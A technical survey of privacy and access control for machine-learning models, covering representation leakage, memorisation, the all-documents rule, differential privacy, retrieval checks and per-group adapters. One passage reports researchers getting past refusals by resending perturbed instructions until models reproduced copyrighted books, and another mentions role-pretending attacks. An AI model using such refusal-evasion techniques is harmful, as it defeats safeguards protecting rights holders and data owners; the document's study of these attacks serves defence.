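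- The worst-case leakage depends on which inputs are possible, not on how likely they are. It equals log₂ Σ max Pr(*z* | *x*), where the maximum is over all inputs *x* and the sum is over all representations *z*.
- Under the assumption about labels, learning the label makes some inputs less likely but rules none out. The worst-case leakage is therefore the same whether or not the attacker knows the label, and usefulness can't exceed that either.

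The second formula shows how strict the definition is. Suppose the encoder sends only its own verdict, "urgent" or "routine". Each verdict has probability 1 for some letters, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the leakage is 1 bit. The verdict reveals something that the staff's label doesn't, such as whether a letter marked routine sounds urgent.

More demanding tasks allow larger worst-case leaks. The table applies the theorem to labels that are all equally common.

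| Number of labels | Accuracy | Lowest possible *γ* (bits) | Worst-case gain over knowing the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.26 | at least 1.2 times |
| 2 | 90% | 0.85 | at least 1.8 times |
| 10 | 90% | 3.17 | at least 9 times |
| 100 | 90% | 6.49 | at least 90 times |

A drafting model chooses among far more than 100 possible replies. Exact accuracy is a poor measure of a reply's quality, but Stadler and colleagues also proved the theorem for mutual information, the average number of bits the representation reveals about the label. On that measure too, the worst-case leak must be at least as large as the usefulness.

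### Noise and compression don't avoid the trade-off

Some researchers hoped that least-privilege learning would be a cheaper alternative to differential privacy, which protects people by adding carefully measured noise. In the local version, the user's device adds the noise before sending anything. An encoder satisfies local differential privacy with parameter *ε* if no representation is more than 2^*ε* times as likely for one input as for another. (Most researchers use *e* in place of 2.)

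Suppose the office's encoder sends its true verdict 90% of the time and the opposite verdict 10% of the time. It is then 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely to send "urgent" for a letter it judges urgent as for one it doesn't, so *ε* is log₂(9), or about 3.17. The least-privilege leakage is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.85 bits. If the staff almost always agree with the encoder's true verdict, the company can predict their label with just under 90% accuracy. The encoding's usefulness is then just under 0.85 bits, which nearly reaches the theorem's limit.

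Stadler and colleagues proved that any encoder with local differential privacy at level *ε* also satisfies least privilege with *γ* = *ε*. The converse doesn't hold, because differential privacy limits the risk for every individual, while their measure averages over the population. The privacy parameter limits usefulness in both cases, so they conclude that least-privilege learning can't provide the alternative its supporters wanted, one that sacrifices less usefulness.

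Compression faces the same limit. The information bottleneck is a training method that rewards a representation for information about the label and penalises it for information about the input. Song and Shmatikov's second censoring method added a penalty for one sensitive attribute, and aimed to maximise

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) − *β* *I*(*Z*; *X*) − *λ* *I*(*Z*; *S*)

Here *I* is mutual information, and *β* and *λ* set the strength of the penalties. The conditional entropy bottleneck, a variant, penalises only the information about the input that the label doesn't already provide. When no such information remains, this penalty agrees exactly with perfect least privilege. Otherwise, it measures average information, while Stadler and colleagues consider the attribute for which the attacker gains most.

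Encrypted computation avoids the trade-off, because the company never sees the representation in readable form. But Staab and colleagues judge that it isn't yet practical for many large-scale applications. Encryption also doesn't change what the weights contain, because ideal encrypted training produces the same model as ordinary training.

### Tests on faces and other data

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute might not interest anyone. Stadler and colleagues therefore tested 12 ordinary yes-or-no attributes, including "smiling", "oval face" and "male", using LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face images. In each experiment, a small network learned to predict one attribute, and an attacker tried to infer another from the network's last layer. The attacker had a fifth of the images as labelled examples. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

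For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was greater than the model's usefulness. For example, a model trained to detect smiles made it easier to infer whether a person was white, and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

Stadler and colleagues then trained the model to hide the attribute that leaked most for each task. That attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, and in every case the attacker could still find an attribute for which the gain exceeded the model's usefulness.

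The same pattern appeared in earlier layers, in a different type of network, and in hospital records from Texas. It also appeared when the user sent gradients instead of representations, which matters for federated learning. With census data and another censoring method, the attacker's gain exceeded the model's usefulness for two of the four attributes tested.

An attacker's gain can exceed the model's usefulness and still be small. If 90% of people share a label, even a perfect classifier has a usefulness of only log₂(1 / 0.9), or 0.15 bits. To exceed that, an attacker would need to do only slightly more than 1.11 times as well as someone who knows the label. The experiments show that leaks of ordinary attributes are common, but not that all of them are serious.

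### How far the result reaches

The theorem is about representations that a user sends to a service, so it doesn't limit what a model's weights must contain. Brown and colleagues' work on memorisation and Song and Shmatikov's reuse of trained layers are more relevant to the weights. The theorem also has little bearing on the firm's normal service, where the serving job receives the whole letter. It would matter if the firm promised offices that their letters were safe because only a representation left the building.

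The theorem would also hold with no unseen inputs, even if the firm had a complete list of the letters its clients could send. The list would let the firm work out what information the task requires, but the encoder still couldn't send only that information.

The broadest part of the definition is "every possible attribute". In the proof, the attribute that leaks most is in effect the exact input, combined with a random number that makes all its values about equally likely. If an attacker who knows the label has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, a 1.8-fold gain raises that chance to 1.8 in a million, which few people would worry about. Some sensitive attributes cannot leak that much. If an attacker can already guess the attribute from the label with 80% accuracy, as with the clients who owe tax, the largest possible gain is 1.25-fold (1 / 0.8).

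Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower definition might allow a better trade-off, perhaps one covering only attributes an attacker could identify efficiently. The narrower definition would drop the original promise to reveal nothing else, but it might be closer to what most users want.

The result also doesn't apply when the input completely determines the label. If the task is to say whether a letter has more than 500 words, the office's computer can count them and send only the answer, which achieves *γ* = 0. But an encoder that can already work out the answer has little need for the service. Tasks in which some labels are impossible for some inputs fall between this case and the theorem's assumption, and Stadler and colleagues leave those for future work.

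Hiding a single named attribute can work well. Song and Shmatikov's second censoring method reduced the attacker's accuracy on scene types from 31.0% to 2.3%, compared with 1.4% for guessing, while accuracy on the indoor-or-outdoor task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. Their attack to undo the censoring raised the attacker's accuracy to only 3.1%. The method did much worse on face identification, where task accuracy fell from 77.3% to 29.6% and the attacker could still often tell whether two faces came from the same photo. The firm would therefore have to test each combination of task and attribute.

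No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to challenge the theorem directly, but some newer defences have narrower goals that it doesn't rule out. *InfoDecom* (2025) tries to stop a company from reconstructing a user's picture by removing visual information the task doesn't need, then adding enough noise to guarantee a chosen level of protection. When the researchers skipped the first step, they had to add more noise and accuracy fell, so removing unneeded information is useful even if nobody can remove all of it.

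*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) tests whether an attacker can infer one particular attribute from a representation. It recommends measuring how much the representation adds to what population statistics already reveal. Otherwise a test may count an attribute as leaked by the representation when an attacker could have guessed it from those statistics alone.

If the firm does send representations between computers, it should give them the same label as the letters they came from, as Weissman's high-water mark would. It can then choose a few attributes whose exposure would do real harm, such as a client's identity or tax debts, and test how well an attacker can infer each one. Song and Shmatikov similarly recommend that regulators control how people use a model, since it may be impossible to list everything it has learned.

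## Deciding who may use a model trained on restricted documents

If the accountancy office fine-tunes a model on the files on its server, the model's weights don't include the files' access control lists. The receptionist can't open the payroll spreadsheet, but she may learn what is in it from a model trained on it.

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes the same problem in a large company. Bob doesn't work in human resources and isn't allowed to read the company's pay policies. The company fine-tunes a model on internal documents that include those policies, then lets Bob use it. He can now get the contents of the policies by asking the model about them, or see them by accident when it helps him write an email. Training has removed the barriers between departments without anyone changing a document's access list.

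### Copying, paraphrase and inference

Suppose the payroll folder holds a memo stating that staff with ten years' service get a 4% bonus. The model might repeat that sentence word for word. It might also suggest 4% when the receptionist asks what bonus would be fair for a long-serving colleague, which discloses the policy without copying anything. Or she might have it draft letters to 20 clients, notice that only one letter offers a payment plan, and infer that its recipient owes tax.

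Researchers have mostly measured copying, because it is easiest to check. They distinguish memorisation, in which the weights encode a passage, from extraction, in which someone gets the model to output it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

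Models can also reproduce much longer passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If the model complied, they kept asking for more, then measured how much of the book it had reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches.

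Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers kept sending them the instruction with random changes, such as swapped letters or shuffled words, until each model complied. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Attempts needed to get past the refusal | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
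| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These were the best runs, and most experiments across 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. All four companies have since released newer models. Famous books also appear many times on the web, and passages repeated more often in a model's training data are easier to extract. The office's memo probably exists in one copy, and the receptionist doesn't have its opening words.

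However, the office would train on the memo last. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites earlier research in which models were more likely to memorise data from late in training, but adds that other features of late-stage training may counteract this.

Newer models seem to copy less of their training text. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found lower rates of memorisation in Gemma 3 than in any earlier model it compared, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the decline continued. Neither audit detected personal information in the copied text. But near copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones in Gemma 3, so a test that counts only exact matches would miss most of the copying. No comparable figure exists for paraphrase, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a model can paraphrase sensitive material it hasn't memorised exactly.

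A test can also falsely indicate a leak. If the office's model completes "Thank you for your letter of 3 March" with a promise to reply within five days, it may only be predicting a common phrase. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that producing a passage from the training data isn't enough to show memorisation. The tester also has to run the same procedure on similar text that the model never saw and compare the success rates.

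Even a sound test shows only what an attacker extracted with one method. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) points out that success in a targeted attack doesn't predict what a model will output in ordinary use. The office therefore can't rely on testing alone to decide who may use the model. The receptionist might never see payroll data that an attack extracted, and a failed attack wouldn't prove that the payroll is safe.

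### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule that requires no such measurement. A company may give a user a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document used to fine-tune it. To build a model for a particular group, the company may therefore fine-tune only on documents that everyone in the group may read.

If everyone who can use a model is allowed to read every restricted document it was trained on, they could learn anything the model copies, paraphrases or implies about those documents by reading them. This holds for any model size or training method, and however many questions an attacker asks. An administrator can check that this condition is met by comparing access lists, without examining the model's weights.

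The rule assumes that the base model holds nothing secret and that the documents' access lists are correct. If somebody has accidentally shared the payroll with the whole office, the rule lets everyone use a model trained on it, which makes an unnoticed mistake much easier to exploit. Access lists also change after training, so the office has to keep comparing them with the model's own list.

In an office that used Bell and LaPadula's levels instead of access lists, the rule would amount to applying Weissman's high-water mark to the model, so only someone cleared for all of its sources could use it.

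### Choosing the documents and the users

The rule leaves open which documents to use. Bhatt and colleagues turn this into a problem about a bipartite graph, a diagram with two sets of points in which lines run only from one set to the other. Here one set is the documents and the other is the users, and a line joins a user to a document if that document's list includes the user. (A point can also stand for a group, such as the payroll team.)

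A biclique is a selection of users and documents in which every chosen user has a line to every chosen document. The rule requires this, so a model may be trained on the documents in any biclique and used by the people in it.

Say the accountancy office now has five staff and six documents:

- Documents 1 and 2, the staff handbook and a set of reply templates, are open to all five.
- Documents 3 and 4, two guides to difficult tax cases, are open to the partner, the clerk and an accountant.
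- Document 5, the payroll, is open to the partner and the clerk.
- Document 6, a plan to sell the firm, is open to the partner.

The diagram has 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 19 lines. If the office can afford only one model, it has four sensible choices. The third column gives the number of lines in the biclique, which is the number of users times the number of documents.

| Training documents | Users | Pairs | What the office loses |
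|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Partner | 6 | Four of the five staff get no model |
| 1 to 5 | Partner, clerk | 10 | The model knows nothing of the sale, and three staff get no model |
| 1 to 4 | Partner, clerk, accountant | 12 | The model can't help with payroll or the sale, and the receptionist and a trainee get no model |
| 1 and 2 | All five | 10 | The model knows only the handbook and the templates |

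The third choice is best by this count. But it weights every document and every user equally, so a payroll assistant for two people scores the same as a handbook assistant for five. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weights for documents and users as a possible extension. If the office mainly wants help with payroll and counts document 5 as three documents, the second choice scores (4 + 3) × 2 = 14, beating the third, which stays at 12.

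Anybody can compare four choices by hand, but a large company may have millions of documents. If the administrator names the users in advance, a program can simply go through the documents once and keep those whose access lists include every named user. If the users aren't named in advance, finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut based on the fact that many documents in a company share the same list. The program takes each different list in turn as a starting point. The office has four different lists, and with the one on document 3 the steps are:

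1. Find every document whose list includes the partner, the clerk and the accountant. These are documents 1 to 4.
2. Find everyone who may read all four. These are the same three people.
3. Drop the result if it has fewer users or documents than the administrator's minimum.
4. Multiply users by documents, which gives 12, and keep the largest result from all the starting points.

If the administrator requires at least four users, step 3 removes everything except the model trained on documents 1 and 2.

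The shortcut always finds the largest biclique when that biclique's users are exactly those on some document's list, as they are here because the groups are nested. It can fail when lists only partly overlap. Suppose an office has two partners, three clerks and three client folders, each open to both partners and a different clerk. The shortcut starts from each folder's list, finds no other folder that all three people may read, and returns 1 × 3 = 3 pairs. The two partners could share a model trained on all three folders, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, but the shortcut never tries that group because no folder is open to the partners alone.

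The first office could also train all four models and give each person the best one they may use. The partner's would cover six documents, the clerk's five, the accountant's four, and the receptionist's and trainee's two each. Those add up to 19, so nobody would lose anything, but the office would have to train and maintain four models. Separate adapters can reduce this work.

Bhatt and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, report that the company's Copilot Tuning product uses a first version of the method. The product lets large companies fine-tune models on their own documents. Their paper gives no figures for how many documents or users a typical customer has to leave out.

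### Where the rule is too strict

The rule is close to a ban for the software firm that builds the reply-drafting program. None of the 20 offices it serves may read another's letters, so nobody at any office would be permitted to use a model trained on all 100,000 letters. The firm could train 20 models on 5,000 letters each, but then an office dealing with an obscure tax relief would not benefit from another office's letter about it. *DOMBA* (2024) found in experiments that training a separate model for each access level can substantially reduce usefulness, because each level has too little data.

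Deciding who may use a model also means considering who will receive its output. When Alice asks an assistant to draft an email to Bob, Bhatt and colleagues want both of them to have access to all the data used to produce the draft, including the fine-tuning data. If Bob is outside the organisation, the assistant must use a general public model instead. Every reply that the firm's program drafts goes to a client outside the office who may not read anyone else's letters, so the firm would have nothing to sell if it applied the rule strictly.

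Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception for documents that an assistant fetches while handling a request, since Alice can look at a document and agree to share it. They don't extend the exception to fine-tuned models, and it is hard to see how they could, because Alice can't tell which of 5,000 letters influenced a sentence.

The same difficulty is greater for a whole organisation. If all staff are to share one model, it may be trained only on documents that all of them may read, which probably include the handbook but not the files that hold the organisation's expertise. The rule also treats every document as if the model had learned all of it. Even if all the model learned from a restricted report was where to put the date, the rule would still bar anyone who may not read that report from using the model.

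### What differential privacy can promise

Differential privacy looks like a way out, because it limits what a model can reveal about any one document without excluding any users. In this version the noise goes in during training, when the usual methods also cap the influence of each example. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single document. In the simplest form of the definition, a training method *M* is differentially private with parameter *ε* if, for every set *S* of possible models,

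Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

If *ε* = 2, then e^*ε* is about 7.4. Let *S* be all the models that would suggest a 4% bonus. If training without the memo has a 1% chance of producing such a model, training with it has at most a 7.4% chance. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the memo was or wasn't in the training data can't become more than 88% sure that it was, whatever they ask the model.

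Differential privacy gives a proved limit on leakage that covers paraphrase and inference as well as copying. It has been used in practice to train a language model, a version of Google's Gemma described in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025).

But the guarantee covers one document at a time, and company secrets are seldom in only one document. The plan to sell the firm might appear in 50 emails, drafts and spreadsheets, none of which the receptionist is allowed to read. Removing one of them from the training data can change a probability by a factor of up to e². The parameters add, so the probability can differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰ between a model trained on all 50 and one trained on none.

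| Related documents | Total *ε* | Largest change in a probability | How sure an attacker could become, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times | 98.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |
| 50 | 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ times | Practically certain |

At a total *ε* of 100, the guarantee no longer rules anything out. To bring the total back to 2 for the whole group, the office would need *ε* = 0.04 for each document, which in the simplest methods means about 50 times as much noise. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this would make a model useless in practice, and that a useful model often needs a large *ε* even for single documents.

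The table gives a ceiling on leakage, and actual leakage could be far lower. An *ε* of 100 means that nobody has proved the 50 documents safe, not that they will leak. Someone also has to judge which documents belong together, and an administrator who can list all 50 could leave them out of training.

Differential privacy is also limited because it hides only what is peculiar to one document. It lets the model learn what many documents have in common, since that is what makes the model useful, so less noise or better algorithms won't remove this limit. A pay policy that shapes hundreds of confidential letters is one such common pattern. The office wants the model to learn the policy for the partner's use but also wants to keep it from the receptionist.

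### The case for accepting some risk

Bhatt and colleagues reject, with good reason, basing access control on differential privacy, filters or any other defence that only makes a leak less likely. Removing names and tax numbers doesn't remove a business strategy. A filter on the model's answers can detect account numbers, but it can't determine whether an answer to Bob came from a document he may not open. It can also miss a disguised answer, such as a suggestion to meet on 7 May from which Bob learns that a project earned $7 million.

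An attacker can also keep trying. If a defence stops 999 attempts in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the book experiments, more than 5,000 versions of the same request failed on GPT-4.1 before one succeeded.

Even so, companies routinely accept a small risk of a leak. An accountant who has read the tax guides may mention them to the trainee over lunch. An employee who sends 5,179 strange requests to the company's own model does so from a named account, which the company can limit and log. For the reply templates and tax guides, the company may reasonably accept a small chance of a leak in exchange for a model that everyone can use.

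Several research groups are working on that kind of protection. DOMBA trains two models on separate sets of documents and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the less confident prediction, so a restricted fact that only one model has learned has little effect on the answer. This works only if all the documents that contain the same secret go to the same model. *Permit* (2026) instead uses one model and changes its internal representations according to the user's permissions.

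Researchers score such methods by how often they fail. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a violation rate, which counts how often terms restricted to one department appear in an answer, and the share of attacks that succeed when a user pretends to have another role. A buyer would be getting a control with a failure rate, whereas an ordinary file server either opens the payroll or refuses. Counting restricted terms would also tend to miss the 4% bonus, which reveals the policy in ordinary words.

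The office could reasonably use both approaches. It would leave the payroll and the sale plan out of any shared model, because one leak would do lasting harm, and train a shared model on the tax guides, with filters and logging. Somebody would still have to sort the documents by how much harm a leak would do, but that is easier to judge than how much a model has memorised.

### Models trained on classified material

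Many of the AI models that governments used in 2026 hadn't learned from classified documents, so decades of labelling documents by level may not have settled how to label a model. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department agreed in May to put seven companies' AI systems on its classified networks. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over restrictions on their use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A model on such a network can read a secret report and answer questions about it without any change to its weights.

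That may change. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan, reported in March 2026, for companies to train military versions of their models in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The reported plan covers who may access the data during training but includes no rule for who may use the model afterwards.

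No government appears to have published a rule giving a trained model the highest classification found in its training data. The closest guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA released in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), it recommends giving an AI system's inputs and outputs the same classification.

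If an answer must be classified as highly as its most restricted input, its classification depends on what counts as an input. Suppose a model trained on secret reports gets an unclassified question. If only the question counts, the answer is unclassified, even if it repeats a secret report. If the training data counts too, every answer is secret, even one unrelated to the reports.

A similar rule applies to US government systems that don't hold classified information. Under the FIPS 199 standard, such a system takes the highest impact rating of anything it handles, as Polygraf AI's *How to Build a Data Classification Policy for AI Systems* explains. The rating determines how well the agency must protect the machine that stores the weights, but not which staff may query the model. Everforth ECS, a contractor that sells security services, gives the plainest statement of the high-water mark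 for models. It asserts that models trained on sensitive data inherit the data's classification, but cites no government rule.

Since March 2026, Australia's information security manual has barred organisations from training models on their data without the explicit consent of the data's owners, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. Consent determines whether a document may be used for training, but an owner who agrees still needs to know who will use the model.

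Some secrecy rules may not be public, and an agency may well treat a model trained on restricted documents as highly classified by default. This would greatly restrict its use. Suppose a model trains on reports from four compartments, and 30% of analysts have access to each one, independently of the others. If users needed access to all four, only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of analysts would qualify, which is about eight in an agency with 1,000. If the agency ignored the compartments and went by clearance level alone, hundreds of people could question the model about operations they aren't supposed to know exist.

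Some suppliers avoid this decision by not training the model on restricted documents. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, describes such a system in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*. The model fetches documents when an analyst asks a question, and analysts can retrieve only what their job allows. Each document keeps its own access list, which the system can check on every request.

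## Keeping restricted knowledge in separate parts

If the accountancy office trains one model for everyone, it must either leave out the payroll or shut out the receptionist. It can avoid that choice by keeping the payroll out of the weights that everyone uses. A program could fetch the payroll file when the clerk asks about it. Or the office could train a small removable piece of the model on the payroll and load it only for the clerk and the partner. The office could also give one model access to everything and train it to answer each person according to their permissions.

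| Design | Where the payroll is | What stops the receptionist from getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | In its original file | The search program, before any text reaches the model |
| Separate adapters | In a removable set of weights | The program that loads weights for each request |
| Learned permission | In the shared weights or the model's input | The model's own behaviour |

If a system keeps restricted knowledge in a retrieval store or separate adapters, ordinary code decides whether to load it, and the model can't leak what hasn't been loaded. A model that is instead trained to decide who may see restricted data, such as payroll records, always has access to that data, so a single failed refusal discloses it.

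### Checking access when the system fetches documents

Retrieval usually relies on an index, in which a program stores each passage from the office's files as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The program converts each question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds their text to the model's input.

The program must check access before it adds the text, and preferably before it searches. Suppose it finds the ten closest passages for the trainee, then discards eight because they come from the payroll. The model then has only two passages, although the staff handbook may contain others that would help. If the program searches only the documents the trainee may read, it can return ten useful passages. The index needs the same protection as the documents, because its lists of numbers represent their text.

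If the partner removes the accountant from a tax guide's access list at noon, the system checks the next request against the new list, without retraining. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked for authorization.

Retrieval can't fully replace training, however. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) note that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to favour evidence near the beginning and end. Their adapters covered an average of more than 50 million tokens each. Bhatt and colleagues also see retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning, which they say embeds specialist knowledge more effectively. A few retrieved letters can show the drafting program how the office answered a similar client, but they can't convey habits spread across 5,000 letters.

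### Replies that several people will read

A search program that checks only the person who typed the request can still disclose restricted material to whoever else reads the reply. Bhatt and colleagues therefore require every participant in an interaction to have access to every document the system fetches. If *D*ₖ is the set of documents that person *k* may read, the system may use only

*D*₁ ∩ *D*₂ ∩ … ∩ *D*ₙ

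which is the set of documents that all *n* people may read. In the office, the partner may read six documents, the accountant four and the trainee two. If the partner wants a summary to send to both colleagues, the system may fetch only the handbook and the reply templates. Copying in another person can only shorten the list.

In a shared document, the participants include everyone who may read it, even if only one person is typing. Access can also change after the model writes the text. If the partner later shares a note with the trainee, the trainee may see material from files they can't open. The office should therefore restrict the note as tightly as its sources, following Weissman's high-water mark.

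Access should depend on who is asking, as Bhatt and colleagues argue, and a program can check that against an access list. The assistant can't reliably detect a dishonest request, because a manager and a thief might ask for the same figure in the same words. Reviewing each draft isn't enough either, because the partner can easily miss a disguised figure, like the 7 May meeting date.

Bhatt and colleagues still allow the partner to use a document that a recipient can't open if the partner explicitly consents. The request for consent should name the document and come before the model reads it. An assistant that sends messages without review must leave the document out.

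Clients can't open any of the office's six documents, so the assistant would need consent to use even a reply template. Staff who see a request for every letter will probably start approving them without reading them. The office could mark the templates as safe to send to clients and require consent only for everything else.

### One adapter for each access group

An adapter lets a model learn from restricted documents without changing its shared weights. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves an existing table of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

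*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the 131,072 numbers in *B* and *A*, less than 1% of the number in *W*. Leaving out *BA* gives exactly the original model, so the office can withdraw an adapter without changing anything else.

AdapterSwap uses one or more adapters for each access group:

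1. Sort the documents into groups with the same access rules, and train adapters on each group separately.
2. When a question arrives, score how well it matches each adapter's documents.
3. Exclude the adapters the user may not use.
4. Load the best match among those that remain.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on documents from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group. They gave the model the first half of a document and measured how well it predicted the rest. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last column shows the results of averaging the two best-matching adapters.

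| Base model | With access to every adapter | Without the document's own adapter | Two adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Removing the right adapter made the model much worse at completing the document, as it should. But the adapters had trained on these documents ten times, so the test measures memory more than generalisation. The low figures in the first column don't show that an adapter trained on old letters would help with new ones.

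For three of the four models, averaging two adapters gave worse results than excluding the right adapter, even though the right one was among the two at least 82% of the time. This matters for anyone who is allowed to read several groups of documents.

Separation also protects restricted documents, but not restricted facts that appear in other documents. If the partner mentions the plan to sell the firm in a note attached to a tax guide, the tax adapter may learn about the sale. In effect, the all-documents rule has to apply to each adapter separately.

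### Testing whether the separation works

A programming mistake could still send payroll documents to the wrong adapter, or load the payroll adapter for the receptionist. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit for such mistakes. The paper defines a security domain as a set of records with identical access rules. An auditor asks a question about one domain while posing as somebody with access to it, then asks again as somebody with access only to other domains. If the separation works, the answers should differ measurably. The researchers call this difference the access advantage and measure it in two ways.

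The utility gap index (UGI) compares the quality of the answers. Write *U*(*i*, *j*) for the model's score on questions about domain *i* with the adapter for domain *j* loaded. The index is the average, over all pairs of domains without overlap, of

|*U*(*i*, *i*) − *U*(*i*, *j*)|

If the model answers 70% of payroll questions correctly with the payroll adapter and 20% with the tax adapter, the gap for that pair is 0.5.

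The domain distinguishability index (DDI) uses membership inference, which tests for signs that a model trained on a particular text, such as unusually low error on that text. With the payroll adapter loaded, the auditor uses such a test to try to tell payroll documents from tax documents. One version of the index is the probability that the test ranks a random payroll document above a random tax document, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

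Jayaraman and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. With one domain's adapter loaded, the UGI reached about 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that they divided into ten domains, but was close to zero on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. An algorithm had created the PubMedQA domains by grouping similar questions from a single collection, so one domain's adapter was about as useful as another's. A low UGI therefore doesn't prove a leak, because it can also mean that the domains are alike. The DDI was at least 0.93 on the other four datasets, and between 0.77 and 1.00 on PubMedQA, depending on the model and the test.

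Jayaraman and colleagues take a higher DDI to mean better access control, but Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, interpret it in the opposite way. They measured a DDI of about 0.65 and concluded that separate adapters don't give strong privacy guarantees, because the result was better than guessing.

Both readings have some basis, since the index measures how clearly a loaded adapter shows traces of its training data. Clear traces suggest that the right adapter is loaded, but they also let its users work out which documents it was trained on. Those users are allowed to read the documents anyway, so this is a problem mainly if unauthorized people get the adapter. The office most wants to know whether the receptionist can get a particular payroll fact without the payroll adapter. Neither index tests this directly, so an auditor should also ask the model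 for such facts.

### Users with access to several domains

The clerk may read the handbook, the tax guides and the payroll, so an adapter trained on only one of these is not enough. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to serve users with access to several domains. "Activate" runs all the permitted adapters at once and averages their effects inside the model. "Merge" combines the adapters' weights into one new adapter beforehand. "Union" trains a new adapter from scratch on all the documents in the permitted domains.

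The table shows the UGI for Llama-3.1-8B when users had access to two domains, based on the share of exactly correct answers. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, GPQA has difficult science questions, and RCV1 is a collection of news stories.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
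| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to interference between adapters, which worsens answers even for users who have access. Union's lead over Merge therefore roughly measures what separate training loses compared with joint training. The loss was large on SimpleQA and moderate on WMDP. With more than two domains, Merge overtook Activate but kept getting worse, while Union still performed well with more than four.

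A better way of merging might reduce the loss. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested the popular explanation that adapters interfere because their changes to the weights point in overlapping directions. They compared ordinary averaging with a method that averages the direction and size of each change separately. On pairs of SimpleQA domains, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.00532 with both methods. This is only weak evidence that direction is not the main problem, because a score of about half a percent means the model gained almost nothing from the merged adapters, so the experiment was unlikely to show much difference between any two methods.

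### Teaching the model to withhold answers

With learned permission, the model is trained to restrict what it tells each user, so the office needs neither separate adapters nor a filter on what the model reads. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, adds a subtle user-dependent signal to each query and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks the user as authorised. SudoLM (2025), a separate system, also trains the model to take the user's authorisation into account.

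Databases are useful for testing this idea because a program can determine the correct decision exactly. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) added access rules to Spider and BIRD, two collections of database questions. Each database had four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read very little. The model received a question, the user's role and the rules, and had to write a database query or refuse. The two test sets contained 19,600 and 35,800 requests.

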